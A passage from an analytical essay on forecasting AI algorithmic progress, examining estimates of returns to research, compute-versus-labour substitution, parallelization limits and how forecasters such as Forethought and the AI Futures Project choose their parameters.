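where L is research labour, K is computing power for experiments, and α is the labour share. If K stays fixed, doubling the labour raises the research input by only a factor of 2^α, so the returns to labour alone are α · r.

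Ho and Whitfill put the computing exponent at OpenAI near two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. Applying this split to reinforcement learning lowers the median of r from 1.58 to 0.53 and the 90% interval to 0.15–1.2. With β at 1.02, each doubling would then take 1.4 times as long as the last, instead of 0.66 times as long.

Even that may be too high, because the original estimate counted only authors, and computing power was growing too. If computing power grew as fast as it did in the largest Atari runs, total research input doubled about every nine months. The ratio of growth rates then falls to 0.8, and a third of that is 0.27. The largest runs probably overstate the computing power most researchers had, so 0.27 is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

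*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the Jones law with computing power for experiments as the only research input. Under this assumption, adding AI researchers has no effect, and halving the growth rate of computing power eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

Researchers' own guesses, by contrast, imply a lower exponent. According to Forethought, AI researchers interviewed for the scenario *AI 2027* expected to make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the computing power. That gives an exponent of about 0.22, a third of Ho and Whitfill's figure. But these guesses are opinions about a situation that few of the researchers have experienced.

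### Can labour replace computing power?

The formula above also assumes that labour can replace computing power at a steady rate, however scarce computing power becomes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula holds when σ = 1. The inputs replace each other more easily when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress, however much there is of the other.

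One attempt to estimate σ examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as relative prices changed from 2014 to 2024. The estimate depended on the definition of the computing input.

| Computing input | Estimate of σ | Standard error, including data uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power for research | 2.58 | 0.68 |
| Number of experiments near the scale of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.30 |

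Computing power became much cheaper compared with wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as if it could replace staff. Experiments near the frontier became more expensive, because the largest models grew, yet companies did not replace them with staff. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is compatible with zero.)

Forecasts depend heavily on which of these estimates is used. Forethought considers a case in which AI raises research labour 900-fold by replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. With a labour share of one third and fixed computing power, research input would rise about 160-fold at σ = 2.58, about 10-fold at σ = 1, and not at all at σ = 0.

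The analysts leaned towards the second estimate but rightly changed their views only a little. They had to guess many of the wages, and they assumed, based on one reported figure for OpenAI, that every company kept the same ratio of research to training computing power in every year. This assumption nearly fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

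Another objection is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. With fixed hardware, researchers could then run more experiments every year, and both inputs would grow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a laptop that could train a model the size of GPT-3. It adds that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

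Efficiency gains increase the number of useful experiments only if small experiments are informative. If researchers need to test ideas on the largest models and use each efficiency gain to make those models larger, the number of useful experiments does not rise. Small experiments may mislead in deep reinforcement learning, since the algorithms that perform best after 200 million frames can do poorly at 100,000 steps.

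### Limits on parallel research

Most growth models also assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

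Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, distinguishes two limits. Experiments have serial depth, meaning some computations must wait for others, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. Researchers must also coordinate, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating work and can combine their results.

In Trammell's model, whichever is scarcer limits progress: research inputs or "parallelization technology", the tools that let many researchers work at once. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. There are three cases:

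1. The tools improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, and the usual result holds.
2. The tools improve more slowly than research inputs but fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, though less sharply.
3. The tools improve only fast enough for steady exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

As a simplification, suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^π. If this limit binds, progress accelerates only if r is above 1/π. At an r of 1.58, π has to be above 0.63. Nobody has measured π, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied.

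Under this argument, a historical estimate of r below one still rules out an explosion on fixed computing power in Trammell's model, but an estimate above one no longer establishes that an explosion would occur.

One reply is that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs immediately. Trammell accepts this but expects it to produce a large one-time jump rather than remove the limit. Another reply is that AI systems with shared memory and continual learning could solve most of the coordination problem, which would leave serial depth as the main constraint. Trammell also points out that automation can speed up research without adding researchers if each system becomes more intelligent or teams of systems think in more varied ways.

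Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate work and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

### How forecasters choose r

Forethought's March 2025 paper lists Epoch AI's estimates of r for several fields, including 1.6 for reinforcement learning. It describes that estimate as less relevant to advanced AI than the 1.4 for image recognition, and notes that the Atari data measure a different type of efficiency. After allowing for new capabilities and improvements made after pretraining, its best guess for r is about 1 to 4. With hardware fixed, the range falls to 0.5 to 2.

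The August paper starts from image recognition alone and reaches its median of 1.2 in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 | Small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Improvements after pretraining | 4 | Judgement |
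| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 | Judgement |
| No larger hardware on which to find new easy gains | 1.7 | Two different doubling times for image recognition |
| Harder progress by 2030 | 1.2 | The assumed limit on software |

The choice of starting field affects the final figure less than the adjustments do. Starting from reinforcement learning's 1.58 and applying the same proportional changes gives about 1.35. The adjustment in the fourth row has more influence. It cuts r by a quarter, but the paper's own median labour share is one half. If computing power had grown as fast as the number of researchers, the cut should also be one half, and the final figure would be about 0.8. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that training runs grew along with computing power, so the number of full-scale experiments did not rise.

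The paper then spreads the probability for r evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6. About 58% of the probability falls above one, which gives the paper's estimate of a roughly 60% chance of acceleration. Combined with the other assumptions, this distribution gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

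In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, instead starts by predicting when AI will automate coding, extending the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. After that, progress in the model depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Lifland's settings for the original model gave this a 38% chance.

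Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning has no direct role in the model. But Kokotajlo, one of its authors, names data efficiency and continual learning as two plausible obstacles to advanced AI, and is unsure how much progress there has been on either.

Lifland and his colleagues say only some of the model's settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the results by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Changes to the model itself had recently moved the group's median by three to five years, more than all the new evidence since April 2025 had.

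In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic had a much larger effect, although most of its key evidence remains redacted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

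They then used several methods to forecast when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The runs of the full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from the same company. The paper also does not establish why its model had been wrong. If the model's structure is wrong, selecting the runs that fit one new observation does not correct it.

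### How to state such a forecast

A forecast of sample efficiency should specify a date, a task and more than one threshold, and show the results under each model side by side. For example, on the simulated dogs and humanoids in February 2026, WIMLE took about 300,000 steps to reach a score of 0.527 and 460,000 to reach 0.75. The doubling times at these scores were 16 and 22 months. The table shows the resulting forecasts for February 2029.

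| Assumption | Steps to reach 0.527 | Steps to reach 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 63,000 | 148,000 |
| The trend continues towards a floor of 50,000 | 103,000 | 182,000 |
| Researchers move to other tasks and set no new record | 300,000 | 460,000 |

A forecaster can attach a probability to each row and a margin of error to each number. Merging everything into one interval would hide that the last row depends on researchers' choices, while the first two depend on what is technically possible. The forecaster should also specify how much computation per sample is allowed and whether agents may learn from earlier recordings.

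By the same principle, returns to research need a grid of thresholds and input measures. This grid uses Dorner's doubling times of 10, 11 and 18 months.

| Research input, 2015–2019 | r at Double DQN's score | r at DQN's score | r at C51's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, doubling every 18.3 months | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| A narrower group, if it doubled every 12 months | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Authors and computing power with equal weights, doubling every 10 months | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

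The published interval of 0.46 to 3.67 belongs to a single cell, the one for authors and DQN's score.

Forecasts need to report uncertainty about the growth law separately. Based on the published estimate, if labour is the only input, the probability that r exceeds the threshold of one is a little over three quarters. If computing power has an exponent of two thirds and stays fixed, the threshold rises to three and the probability falls to roughly 9%. A forecaster who considers the two models equally likely could report the average, about 43%. Reporting both probabilities and the weights is more useful, because an experiment on how much computing power research needs would change the weights, while more Atari results would not.
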